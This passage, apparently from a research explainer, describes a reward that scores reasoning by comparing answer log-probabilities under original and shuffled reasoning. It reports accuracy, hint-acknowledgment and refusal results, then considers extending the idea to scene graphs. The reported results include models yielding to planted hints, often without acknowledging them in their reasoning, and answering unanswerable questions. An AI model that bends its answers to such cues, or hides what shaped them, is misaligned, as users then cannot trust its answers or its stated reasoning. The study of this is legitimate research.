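$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}_j)$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, *s* is the original reasoning, and the s̃ are *M* shuffled versions of it, with *M* = 2 in the experiments. Among correct answers to the same question, those with a higher *F* get a higher reward. A frozen copy of the model from before training computes the probabilities, so *F* measures how much the order of the reasoning matters to that copy. The model being trained may use its reasoning differently.

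Accuracy on the new problems was 46.8%, compared with 41.8% for the answer-only reward. The test had only 500 problems, and the lead shrank to 1.6 points when the researchers drew many responses per problem to get a steadier estimate. The effect on honesty about hints was larger. When a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer, changed the model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 34.0% of the time, compared with 18.8% for the answer-only reward.

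But the model also gave in to hints more often, at a rate of 0.218 compared with 0.139, and declined fewer unanswerable questions on all three tests that measured this. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that when a model relies more on its reasoning, it will also carry bad answers from there into its response. The same could happen with a scene graph, where greater dependence helps only if the graph is right.

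Shuffling wouldn't work for the graph itself, because a list of relations means the same in any order. Rewarding a model for depending on the graph would require edits that change the graph's meaning, such as swapping the mug and the laptop. The model would also need a reward for stating true relations.
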